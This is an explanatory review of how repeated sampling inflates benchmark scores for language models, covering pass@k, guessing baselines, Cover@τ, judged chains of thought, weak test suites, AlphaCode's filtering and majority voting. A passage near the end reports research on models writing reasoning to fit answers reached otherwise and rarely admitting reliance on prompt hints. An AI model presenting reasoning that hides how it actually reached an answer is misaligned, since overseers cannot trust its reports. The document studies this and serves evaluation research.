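Epoch AI had proposed interpreting such a rise by checking whether any earlier run had solved the newly solved problems. If so, models had mainly become more reliable; if not, they could do something new. In the rise from 57% to 87%, about 30 points must come from problems that no earlier run had solved. However, the corrections affected more than 40% of the problems, enough in principle to account for all 30 points.

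Scores on the old set suggest the corrections made a large difference. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, listed OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 as 52% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% on Tier 4, the research-level part of the benchmark. The Decoder reported that the standard GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected Tier 4. The Pro and standard models may have run under different conditions, so the 35-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections.

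An earlier Tier 4 result avoids this problem because it predates the corrections. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems in January 2026. Other models had already solved eleven of the 15 at least once, and no model had solved the other four. Most of its successes were therefore on problems that some model could already solve, as the latent-reasoning reading predicts. But, as on ARC, the earlier successes came from different models.

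Earlier runs on Tier 4 had also varied. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs and eight different problems overall, so the two runs had only four solved problems in common. The second run used different software, which may explain some of the variation.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath, and every problem had been answered correctly by at least one model. 量子位 quotes Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved. He said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. His account is better evidence of reasoning than the score is, though it concerns a single problem. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, including 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. Memorisation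 is therefore harder to rule out for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom built a newer benchmark from 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. They asked five AI systems to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Astra resolved two conjectures (3%), and the other four systems resolved none. Lean checks every step of a proof, so a lucky final answer or a wrong answer key cannot affect the result, provided that the formal statements are right.

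Every system had a budget of $300 per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the budget partly because the mathematician Terence Tao had pointed out that reports of AI solving open problems often leave out the failures and the number of attempts. Without those numbers, a reader can't tell a success rate of one in two from one in a thousand. But a fixed dollar budget still gives a cheap model more tries than an expensive one, so the systems that scored zero didn't all get the same number of tries.

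## Guessing baselines and checks of the written reasoning

Given enough tries, a random guesser can score well on AIME, a competition for American high-school students, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Each guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. By the pass@k formula, random guessing solves 12% of the problems with 128 tries per problem, 23% with 256 and 64% with 1,024.

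Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per problem from the base model Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME set and listed 23 of the 30 problems as solvable. The random program would solve 19 on average, and 23 or more about one time in ten, so the total alone can't rule out guessing.

The number of correct samples on each problem is more informative. Out of 1,024 random guesses, one is right on average, and five or more are right on only about one problem in 240. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its samples, it has about 51 correct answers, far more than random guessing would plausibly produce.

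### Guessers with some knowledge

Guessing solves more problems when it favors common answers. Suppose half of a benchmark's answers fall among the same 50 numbers, and a guesser makes half its guesses from those 50 and half from the other 950. With 128 guesses, it solves 72% of the problems with common answers and about 7% of the rest, or 39% of the whole benchmark. Uniform guessing solves 12%. The wording of a problem can narrow the options further. If a figure contains a region with an area of 288, the area of the whole figure must be larger than 288.

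Language models pick up such regularities in training, so even a very weak model can make informed guesses. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. On problems whose answer is a whole number below 100, picking such numbers at random would be right 1% of the time, so 0.27% is a very low score. But if a model writes the correct answer once in 10,000 tries on average, 10,000 samples have a 63% chance of including it. The model could therefore have reached 57% with little or no ability to solve the problems. Brown and colleagues didn't grade its reasoning, so nobody knows how many of its correct answers were guesses.

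A small set of possible answers makes guessing easier still. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) used a set of probability problems whose answers have only 30 different values. With 8,192 samples, their base model solved every problem at least once. Random guessing among those 30 values would solve 97% of the problems with 100 tries.

To find guessable problems, Yue and colleagues had the model itself, Qwen2.5-7B, answer each AIME 2024 problem repeatedly without a chain of thought. They removed a problem as guessable if the model was right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. They kept problems it often got right, which they considered easy. The filter removed 12 of the 30 problems, and the pass@k curves on the remaining 18 looked much like the originals.

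This baseline is better than uniform guessing because it includes whatever the model knows about likely answers. Yue and colleagues call it a heuristic, and it can err in both directions. The filter may remove problems the model can partly solve, because a model may do some reasoning without writing it down. It may also miss guessable problems, because a partial chain of thought can narrow the options enough for a better guess than the model could make directly.

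### Multiple-choice questions and code

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to guess, and Yue and colleagues removed them from their visual maths benchmarks. Counting how often a model answers each question correctly over repeated tries solves much of the guessing problem. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a random guesser has about a one in ten million chance of picking the right one of five options on all ten tries. But a model that always picks the same letter would be right every time on about a fifth of the questions, so evaluators should shuffle the options between tries.

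*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a scale from 0 to 3 for how easily a system could pass a benchmark by guessing. Tasks such as writing working code score 0. A benchmark scores at least 2 if uninformed guessing succeeds at least 10% of the time. On AIME, random guessing succeeds 0.1% of the time with one try, but more than 10% of the time with 128 tries. A benchmark that is safe from guessing at the usual pass@1 can therefore be unsafe at the values of k that researchers use to measure a reasoning boundary.

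Code is harder to guess because a program must pass many tests. If a wrong program had a 50% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, about one wrong program in a million would pass all 20 tests in a set of 20. Real tests aren't independent, and a program that handles ordinary inputs but fails on unusual ones may pass most of them. False successes on code are therefore more likely to be nearly right programs than lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues note that CodeContests has more thorough tests than older coding benchmarks, which makes such cases rarer.

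If Pythia-160M guessed many of its correct answers on MATH, we would expect the Pythia models to fail on CodeContests, as they did. But they may have failed only because they saw little code in training. Yue and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that base models overtake their trained versions at large k on code as well as on maths, so guessing isn't needed to produce that pattern, though it may exaggerate it on maths.

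### Cover@τ

Dragoi and colleagues propose a score that takes reliability into account. Cover@τ is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the samples is correct. (Here τ is a threshold, not a temperature.) At a very low threshold, the score counts nearly every problem the model ever solves. At τ = 0.8, it counts only those the model gets right at least four times out of five.

The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A solves each of ten problems 30% of the time, while model B solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. At τ = 0.2, A covers 100% of the problems and B covers 60%. At τ = 0.8, A covers none and B still covers 60%. A scores 97% on pass@10 and B scores 60%, so a reader who saw only pass@10 would not learn that B is far more dependable on six of the ten problems.

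Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

The weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) is how fast the chance of at least one success in k tries rises with the success rate. At k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight. At k = 1,024, 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.45%, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model ever solves a problem, rather than how reliably. A random guesser on AIME has a success rate of 0.1%. Thresholds up to 0.1% carry 64% of the weight at k = 1,024, so the guesser scores 64%.

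Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after training with five reinforcement-learning methods. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems, they trained the model on simple equations and polynomial multiplication and tested it on integration. On OMEGA, a maths benchmark, they averaged results over five tasks whose test problems differ in kind from the training problems. PPO predates GRPO, and GSPO is a variant of GRPO. KL-Cov adds a penalty that keeps the model's answers varied, and Unlikeliness gives an extra reward for correct answers to which the model assigned a low probability. The table gives the scores in per cent.

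| Training | Reasoning Gym, pass@1 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.8 | OMEGA, pass@1 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| GSPO | 56.1 | 57.7 | 48.0 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| PPO | 57.9 | 60.0 | 55.7 | 18.4 | 22.7 | 13.7 |
| KL-Cov | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |
| Unlikeliness | 44.0 | 51.7 | 34.0 | 17.0 | 20.9 | 11.9 |

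On Reasoning Gym, GRPO ranks first at τ = 0.2 but third at τ = 0.8, where KL-Cov leads PPO by less than a point. On OMEGA, KL-Cov leads on every measure, while GRPO ties for second at τ = 0.2 and ranks fourth at τ = 0.8. The untrained model solves 14.9% of the OMEGA problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% reliably.

A threshold of 0.2 rules out guessing on most open-ended problems, since even the guesser who knows the 30 possible answers is right only 3.3% of the time. But it also excludes rare successes that come from real reasoning. If a problem takes seven steps and a model gets each right half the time, it solves the problem in 0.8% of its samples, and Cover@0.2 counts the problem as unsolved. The latent-reasoning reading largely concerns such rare successes, so a high threshold can't test it. A threshold a few times above the guessing rate would suit better, perhaps 1% on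 AIME. Even then, as Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge, the score checks only the final answer, so someone still has to read the reasoning.

### Reading chains of thought by hand

Lucky answers should make up a larger share of the correct ones on harder problems. Suppose a model always reaches the right answer when it reasons soundly, and otherwise guesses with a 1% chance of being right. If it reasons soundly in 20% of its samples, about 4% of its correct answers are lucky. If it does so in 1% of them, about half are lucky, and at 0.1% the lucky share is about 91%. A high rate of sound reasoning on easy problems is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning in the correct answers to problems that a model solves only after hundreds of tries.

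Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found right answers with flawed steps across models, datasets and sampling methods. Sampling more answers did not fix the problem, and pass@k was especially vulnerable to it. They concluded that the true limit of repeated sampling is much lower than automatic scoring suggests.

Brown and colleagues checked by hand 105 chains of thought in which the smaller Llama-3 model had reached the expected answer on GSM8K, three for each problem they selected. They judged 96 of them (91%) sound. All 30 chains were sound on the easiest problems, which the model solved in more than 75% of its samples. The count was 28 of 30 on problems with success rates between 25% and 75%, 27 of 30 between 10% and 25%, and 11 of 15 below 10%.

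Three of the four exceptions on the hardest problems came from the problem with the wrong answer key. The larger Llama never gave the key's answer, but the smaller one did at least three times. A weaker model can score a point that a stronger one misses when its wrong answer matches the key. Excluding that problem, 11 of the 12 remaining chains on the hardest problems were sound. This gives some support to the latent-reasoning reading, but with only 12 chains from four problems, the true share of flawed ones could be as high as a third.

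Yue and colleagues looked at harder problems, which a model solved in less than 5% of its samples. They read every chain of reasoning that led to a correct answer and counted the problems with at least one sound chain. This test is less strict than grading each chain, but it suits coverage, which also requires only one success per problem.

| Problems solved less than 5% of the time | Base model | Trained model |
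|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after removing guessable problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Maths problems with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The starting model for the image problems already had some training to follow instructions. On AIME, the base model solved a seventh hard problem, but its chain of thought skipped steps, and the researchers couldn't decide whether the reasoning was sound.

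The GSM8K result is strong for its size. Yue and colleagues drew 128 samples per problem, so a success rate below 5% means at most six correct answers. If most of these had been lucky, few problems would have had a sound chain among them. The AIME result is much less certain, because five out of six is compatible with a true share as low as about 40%. It also comes only from the 18 problems that survived the filter, so we can't use it to estimate how many successes on the 12 guessable problems were sound.

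The two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print in full show how hard it can be to tell whether a chain of reasoning is sound. One problem asks for the number of ways to fill a two-by-three grid with digits so that the rows and columns have given sums. The model worked out that the digits in the top row must add up to 8 and correctly counted 45 ways. A reader can follow the solution from start to finish.

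The other problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model's first two attempts ended in contradictions, which it noticed. On its third attempt, it wrote the sum of the four ownership figures as 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracted 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancelled, and the model reached the correct answer of 73.

Yue and colleagues present this as a correct response, and the method is right. But they chose it from 2,048 samples after checking the answer. Filtering by answer keeps samples whose errors happen to cancel and discards similar ones whose errors don't. Graders would accept the chain for its method or reject it for its arithmetic, depending on how strict they are. With only six problems in the comparison, a few such decisions could change the result.

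### CoT-Pass@K and its judge

Reading chains by hand is too slow for large experiments. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, had another language model read them. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same estimator as pass@k but counts a sample as correct only if its final answer is right and the judge model finds its reasoning correct and complete. Suppose 20 of 1,024 samples have the right answer, but the judge accepts the reasoning in only two of those 20. Then pass@128 is 93%, and CoT-Pass@128 is 23%.

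The judge was an open 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. It was instructed to look for calculation errors, faulty logic, misused concepts and missing steps, and then give a yes or no verdict. Wen and colleagues ran it three times on each chain and reported results under three rules, which accepted a chain if at least one, most or all of the verdicts were positive.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@K but stayed clearly behind on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. Training made less difference on MATH-500 and AMC23, an easier competition set, because the base model found sound solutions within a few tries. They say these problems may have been easy or may have been in the base model's training data. Training did not improve results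 on Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers, whereas the training problems were in maths and had whole-number answers.

The AIME results fit the expectation that lucky answers are most common on hard problems with short answers. In one printed example, about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model wrongly assumed the rhombus was a square and contradicted the problem's statement of where the diagonals meet, but still gave the correct answer of 480.

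On an AIME 2025 geometry problem, the model added four areas and gave the total as 588, the correct answer. But those areas add up to about 522, so 588 did not come from the sum. On another problem from the same year, it wrote a Python program, apparently didn't run it, and gave 259 as the output. That answer is also correct, although the judge found that the program solves the wrong equation. The model probably hadn't memorised these two answers, because Wen and colleagues say the 2025 problems appeared after its training data ended. Lucky guesses are plausible, because even random guessing would produce many of them with up to 1,024 tries per problem.

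These cases confirm that pass@K counts some flawed solutions, but the size of the gap depends on how accurate the judge is. Wen and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand on some of the most difficult problems and printed examples, but did not report an error rate. They say that at least one of the three acceptance rules classified each difficult case correctly, which rules out only cases in which all three verdicts were wrong. Whenever the verdicts disagree, the strictest rule rejects the chain and the most lenient rule accepts it, so one of them must be right.

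They also argue that repeating the verdict makes errors rare. If the judge wrongly accepts a flawed chain 20% of the time, three independent verdicts would all be wrong only 0.8% of the time. But one model reading the same chain three times may well miss the same error each time, so the true figure could be much closer to 20%.

Even a small error rate in the judge matters when there are many samples. If a model reaches the right answer to a problem through 50 flawed chains and the judge has a 0.8% chance of accepting each one, the chance that it accepts at least one is 33%. At 5%, the chance is 92%. CoT-Pass@K therefore has the same weakness as pass@k at large K, though the weakness takes more samples to appear. A judge can also make the opposite error, rejecting chains for missing steps and so marking down a model that writes brief solutions, even if its reasoning is sound.

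*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) audits the metric with the original instructions and three verdicts per solution. In one experiment, a larger token budget changed pass@64 by more than 50 points, but CoT-Pass@64 always equaled pass@64 because the judge accepted at least one solution to every problem with a correct answer. The metric therefore added no information beyond pass@64. Equal scores could mean that the solvers reasoned soundly or that the judge was too lenient. To distinguish the two, the audit corrupts the reasoning and the final answer separately and tests whether the judge detects the errors. It also found that the results depend on whether the judge runs out of tokens before reaching a verdict.

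The results of Wen and colleagues and of Yue and colleagues conflict less than they appear to. An AIME set has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a ten-point gap could come from three problems on which the base model never reasoned soundly. Yue and colleagues checked only a handful of hard problems, used a smaller model, and presented a solution as correct even though it contained arithmetic errors of the kind the judge is instructed to look for. The base model may well be able to reason its way to most of the answers it rarely finds, and guesses may well account for enough of the rest to change a comparison with another model.

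### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

All these checks assume that the chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer, but a model may settle on an answer in some other way and write the reasoning to fit. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews evidence of this. In one experiment, reasoning models that relied on a hint in the prompt mentioned doing so less than 20% of the time.

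This makes both kinds of chain harder to interpret. The model that gave 588 for a sum of 522 may have guessed, or it may have worked out something useful that it didn't write down. A sound chain could be an explanation written for an answer the model already had. Direct answers offer a partial check, because a model that succeeds equally often without a chain of thought probably doesn't need one. Yue and colleagues collected such answers for their filter, and comparing the two success rates on each problem would show where writing the reasoning helped.

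Training on final answers may not make the written reasoning more trustworthy. Wen and colleagues prove that GRPO makes sound chains of reasoning more probable if they lead to the right answer more often than unsound ones and the group of samples is large enough. They acknowledge that the first condition can fail when a model's mistaken habits happen to produce right answers.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a model's answers on Reasoning Gym tasks depended on its chain of thought, and whether an outside checker could recover the answer from the chain alone. RLVR did not improve either property in general, and on 17 tasks the chains became less useful to the checker. The paper's explanation is that models can solve many of these tasks without a chain of thought, so training can raise accuracy without changing the reasoning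 they write.

A more direct test is to insert an error into a chain and see whether the model's continuation follows it. If the answer stays right, the model wasn't relying on that step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses this test and reports that the chain's role depends on the task's difficulty. If models rely on their chains more when tasks are hard, a sound chain is better evidence on the AIME problems that Yue and colleagues examined than on easy ones, where the model may not have needed a chain.

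## Perfect checkers against selection that works in practice

Even a soundly reasoned sample is of little use to someone who can't tell it from thousands of wrong ones. Benchmarks often use checkers that nobody would have in practice, and the same system may do much worse without them.

### Where the filter gets its information

Every filter needs some information about which answers are right. The table sorts common filters by who supplies it.

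| Filter | Source of the information | Would a user have it? | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the task | Whoever states the problem | Yes, if the task comes with examples | A usable system |
| Proof checker | The rules of logic | Yes, if the statement is formal | A usable system |
| Hidden tests | The benchmark's makers | No | An upper bound |
| Answer key | The benchmark's makers | No | An upper bound |
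| Trained scorer | The ratings it learned from | Yes | A usable system |
| Agreement among samples | The model's own answers | Yes | A usable system |

The demonstration pairs in an ARC puzzle are examples included in the task. A reward model, or scorer, is a separate network trained to predict how good an answer is. Agreement usually means majority voting, which picks the most common final answer.

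A proof checker never accepts a wrong proof, even without a correct one to compare it with. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) therefore class it as an oracle in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Anyone who wants to prove a formal statement can run Lean just as a benchmark does, so coverage on formal proofs is also the score of a system people can use in practice.

Brown and colleagues group CodeContests and SWE-bench Lite with formal proofs, as tasks where a computer can check every sample and higher coverage directly means better performance. For the two coding benchmarks, this holds only for someone who has the hidden tests. A contestant never sees the hidden tests of a programming competition, and a developer with a new bug usually has the project's old tests but none that only a correct fix would pass. The 56% coverage on SWE-bench Lite is therefore an upper bound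 on what such a developer could get from the same 250 attempts.

### AlphaCode's million samples and ten submissions

DeepMind's AlphaCode had to choose its answers under roughly the same rules as human contestants. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, tested it on problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Each problem has a long description in English and one or two example tests. The site runs each submitted program on hidden tests and penalises wrong submissions.

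To measure performance under these rules, Li and colleagues defined n@k as the percentage of problems a system solves with n submissions chosen from k samples. The system may use only information that contestants also have, such as the example tests. Pass@k is the same as k@k, where the system submits every sample, so it gives an upper bound. AlphaCode's main score was 10@k, with k as high as a million.

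The largest AlphaCode model has 41 billion parameters and learned from 715 gigabytes of GitHub code, then from past contest problems. For each new problem, it writes half its programs in Python and half in C++. The prompts include random topic tags and difficulty ratings to make the programs more varied.

The system then runs every program on the example tests and discards those that fail, which removes more than 99% of the programs. Out of a million samples from the largest model, about 7,300 pass on average, but the number varies widely, and for about 8% of the validation problems none pass.

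A second model writes additional test inputs to help choose among the remaining programs. The correct outputs are unknown, but the system can still run the programs on these inputs and group those that produce the same outputs. It submits one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to ten. Li and colleagues suggest that this works because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to behave alike. This clustering is in effect a majority vote among programs that have already passed the examples.

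With ten submissions, AlphaCode solved 21.0% of the validation problems from 1,000 samples and 34.2% from a million. In ten simulated Codeforces contests, an average of 54.3% of participants did better than AlphaCode. Without the ten-submission limit, that share fell to 48.8%, but the average number of submissions per solved problem rose from 2.4 to 28.8.

Extra samples raised the score only with filtering. Without it, the score stayed flat, because ten programs picked at random from a million are no better than ten picked from twenty. Clustering needed many samples to be useful. For a model with a billion parameters, it made no difference at 1,000 samples but raised the score from 24.2% to 28.4% at a million. Even with both filtering and clustering, the score remained well below pass@k.

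Li and colleagues also list Codex's results on APPS, another set of programming problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved and shows how much filtering with example tests can recover.

| APPS problems | One sample | One submission from 1,000 filtered samples | All 1,000 samples submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.14 | 22.78 | 25.02 |
| Interview | 0.14 | 2.64 | 3.70 |
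| Competition | 0.02 | 3.04 | 3.23 |

With a single submission, the filter recovered between 70% and 94% of the gain an oracle would give. For Codex-S, choosing by log-probability had recovered only about a sixth of the oracle's gain. However, APPS has weak hidden tests, so a program that passes the examples may also pass the hidden tests without being correct.

### Brute force in AlphaCode

Li and colleagues describe AlphaCode as a search through a huge space of programs, which training on human code makes much smaller. They say that pass@k mostly measures the search aspect of sampling, and warn that raising the solve rate takes exponentially more samples, which soon becomes prohibitive. DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* compares the sampling and filtering to what contestants do, saying it "replaces competitors' trial-and-error process" of debugging and testing. Contestants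 also test their programs on the examples, but they learn from each failure, whereas AlphaCode draws its samples independently.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, called AlphaCode astonishing but saw in it "a substantial component of monkeys typing Hamlet". In *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022), he wrote that DeepMind had trained the monkeys remarkably well but still needed a lot of them. He expected the number of samples to grow exponentially with program length, so if 20 lines take a million samples, 200 lines might take 10^60.

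This extrapolation assumes that every line has the same chance of being right. If one in a million 20-line programs is correct, that chance is about 50%, which is comparable to a careless programmer's and far better than random typing. At 90% per line, a 20-line program would take about eight tries and a 200-line program 1.4 billion. At 99%, 200 lines would take between seven and eight tries. Davis's 10^60 is a reasonable warning about sampling more from AlphaCode, but it would not apply to a moderately more reliable model.

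Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, gave more weight to what the programs did. In *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, he accepted that the system needs a million candidates and example tests, but still found it "absolutely astounding". For one problem, AlphaCode had to recognise a system of linear equations behind a story about singers and find a shortcut for solving it. In an update, he passed on a colleague's point about exponential growth in the computation needed, and compared AlphaCode to a quantum computer without error correction. Such a machine does something far from trivial, but its signal fades exponentially with the number of instructions, so extracting it takes many repetitions. The comparison allows both readings, reasoning and search, because each sample contains some real problem-solving and the repetition makes up for its unreliability.

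Li and colleagues found that larger models gained more from each tenfold increase in samples. This fits the idea of a careless reasoner better than Brown and colleagues' parallel curves do. The two findings may be compatible, because an S-shaped curve is nearly flat at the bottom. At the same number of samples, a weaker model may still be on the flat part while a stronger one has reached the steep part.

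Davis also objected that without the examples, human contestants would mostly manage with a little more work, while AlphaCode's success rate would fall by a factor of about 100. Codex's results on APPS suggest that the drop is larger on harder problems, where correct programs are rarer. Removing the filter reduces its score by a factor of about 5 on introductory problems, 19 on interview problems and 150 on competition problems.

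A commenter on Aaronson's post similarly argued that AlphaCode leaves the judgement to the people who write the examples. Aaronson replied that it would be a huge deal if programming required only a few examples and some English text. He is right about the practical value, but the objection still holds for the question of who deserves credit for the selection.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

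A program can pass every test and still be wrong. To check how often this happens, Li and colleagues read one solution to each of 50 problems per dataset that their one-billion-parameter model had apparently solved. They found that 60% of these solutions were wrong on APPS, 62% on an early version of CodeContests, and 30% on HumanEval, the set of 164 problems that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex.

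They generated more tests for CodeContests by making small changes to existing inputs. They kept a new input only if 30 known correct programs all gave the same output for it, and they removed problems that still had too few tests. With about 200 tests per problem, the share of passing solutions that were wrong fell to 4%. But another 42% were correct programs that ran too slowly for the contest rules, so almost half of the apparent successes would have failed in a real contest. The Codeforces results avoid this problem because the site ran its own tests.

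These rates also depend on the number of samples per problem, which was a million on CodeContests, 10,000 on APPS and 200 on HumanEval. More samples give a weak test suite more chances to let a wrong program through, so HumanEval's 30% might have been higher with a million samples.

Stroebl and colleagues show that such errors limit what repeated sampling can achieve. Suppose a system draws programs until one passes the tests, and the tests accept every correct program. Let r be the chance that a sample is correct and f the chance that a wrong one passes. The program it returns is then correct with probability

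r / (r + (1 − r) · f).

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. More tries make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct.

The researchers estimated values for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. They class 58% of the problems as easy, with r = 0.87, and 42% as hard, with r = 0.13. The tests let through a quarter of the wrong programs, so f = 0.25. On easy problems, a passing program is correct 96% of the time. On hard ones, it is correct only 37% of the time, because the model writes so many wrong programs for each correct one. The cap for the whole benchmark is

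0.58 × 0.964 + 0.42 × 0.374 = 0.716.

The results for different limits on the number of tries follow from the same values.

| Tries allowed | Correct program | Wrong program that passes | No program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 5.0% |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |

Unlimited tries would solve every problem with a perfect checker, but with these tests they add less than 16 points to the single-try score. That would not be enough to match a stronger model that gets 75% right on its first try. The share of wrong programs rises with the number of tries because the system usually solves easy problems right away and spends its later tries on hard ones.

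If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit in this example is two tries. If the harm is more than about five times the good, it is better not to use the model at all. In experiments on HumanEval, when a wrong program was counted as doing four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models plotted. When wrong programs were counted as less harmful, many more tries were worthwhile for some models, such as Code Llama.

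Stroebl and colleagues filtered programs with the original HumanEval tests, then checked the ones that passed against HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests. They did the same with MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks. On both, weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, and many of the models could not have matched a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited samples. Brown and colleagues had found that weaker models overtake GPT-4o with enough samples, but they used the same tests to pick the programs and to score them, so a wrong program that passed counted as a success.

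Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and therefore write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. But their formula gives a simpler explanation. Even if the tests caught the same share of every model's wrong programs, a weaker model's passing programs would be wrong more often because it writes fewer correct programs. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that weaker models make a different kind of mistake.

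The researchers read ten of the wrong programs that had passed the original tests. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. The tests did not expose this error because they contained only whole numbers. Other programs mishandled an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. These programs are close to correct, so they are better evidence of ability than a lucky correct answer on a maths test, but they would still give a user buggy code.

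### The selection plateau on MATH

Maths word problems usually come without examples or tests, so a user has to rely on a trained scorer or on agreement among the samples. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of selecting an answer from the Llama-3 models' samples: the most common answer, the answer from the sample that a reward model scored highest, and the winner of a vote weighted by those scores.

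On MATH, the smaller Llama's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44% between 100 and 10,000 samples, but the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The test used 128 problems, so the 9,900 extra samples per problem produced a correct answer to about 20 more problems, and that method selected the correct answer for about one more. All three selection methods levelled off at around 100 samples.

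Majority voting can miss a rare correct answer no matter how many samples are drawn, because it picks the model's most common answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 2% of the time and one particular wrong answer 10% of the time. Among 10,000 samples, there will be about 200 correct answers and 1,000 copies of the wrong one. The problem counts as solved under coverage, but the vote will almost certainly be wrong. A single sample would do better, with a 2% chance of being correct. If every wrong answer instead had a probability below 1%, the 200 correct answers would win the vote with only 2% of the samples.

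A scorer doesn't have this limitation, since it can in principle pick an answer that appears only once. But it has to be extremely accurate. If one of 1,000 samples is correct and the scorer ranks it above 99% of the wrong ones, about ten wrong answers will still score higher.

If the search reading is right, most of the gain from sampling should disappear without the outside check, and on MATH it did. The plateau in voting is only weak evidence for that reading, because voting fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the correct one, however the correct one was produced. The reward model's failure is more informative, but that was a separate model with 8 billion parameters, so its mistakes are little evidence of how well Llama could pick out correct answers itself. Even perfect selection by sound reasoning might not reach 98.44%, because some of the rare correct answers were probably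 lucky guesses, which a good judge of reasoning would reject.

### Wrong answers that agree

Majority voting over samples, also called self-consistency, works best when a model's mistakes scatter over many answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested whether written reasoning changes how widely they scatter. It used two sizes of Qwen3, an open Alibaba model that can answer with or without a long chain of thought. Both modes use the same parameters, so differences in training can't explain the results.

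Each model answered every problem eight times. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If a problem has n wrong answers, of which n_a give the particular answer a, this chance is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

If four of six wrong answers are 12 and the other two are 15 and 20, C is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4. If all six differed, C would be zero.

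Reasoning raised the average C for both model sizes on all five benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. A model that reasons also gets more problems right, so C might have risen because the remaining errors came from a different set of problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised C in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems.

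A random guesser would almost never give the same wrong answer twice on an open-ended maths problem. When half the pairs of wrong answers match, the model must tend to make particular mistakes, perhaps because of a faulty line of reasoning or a memorised pattern. More samples will then often repeat earlier mistakes, which makes voting less reliable and search less efficient.

Reasoning also helped voting by reducing the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. On these problems, the spread of wrong answers can decide the vote. Althoubi found that the two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of single-sample errors, whether or not the models reasoned. When only a minority of answers were correct, voting chose the correct answer 10% of the time for models that reasoned and 14% for those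 that didn't, but this difference could be chance.

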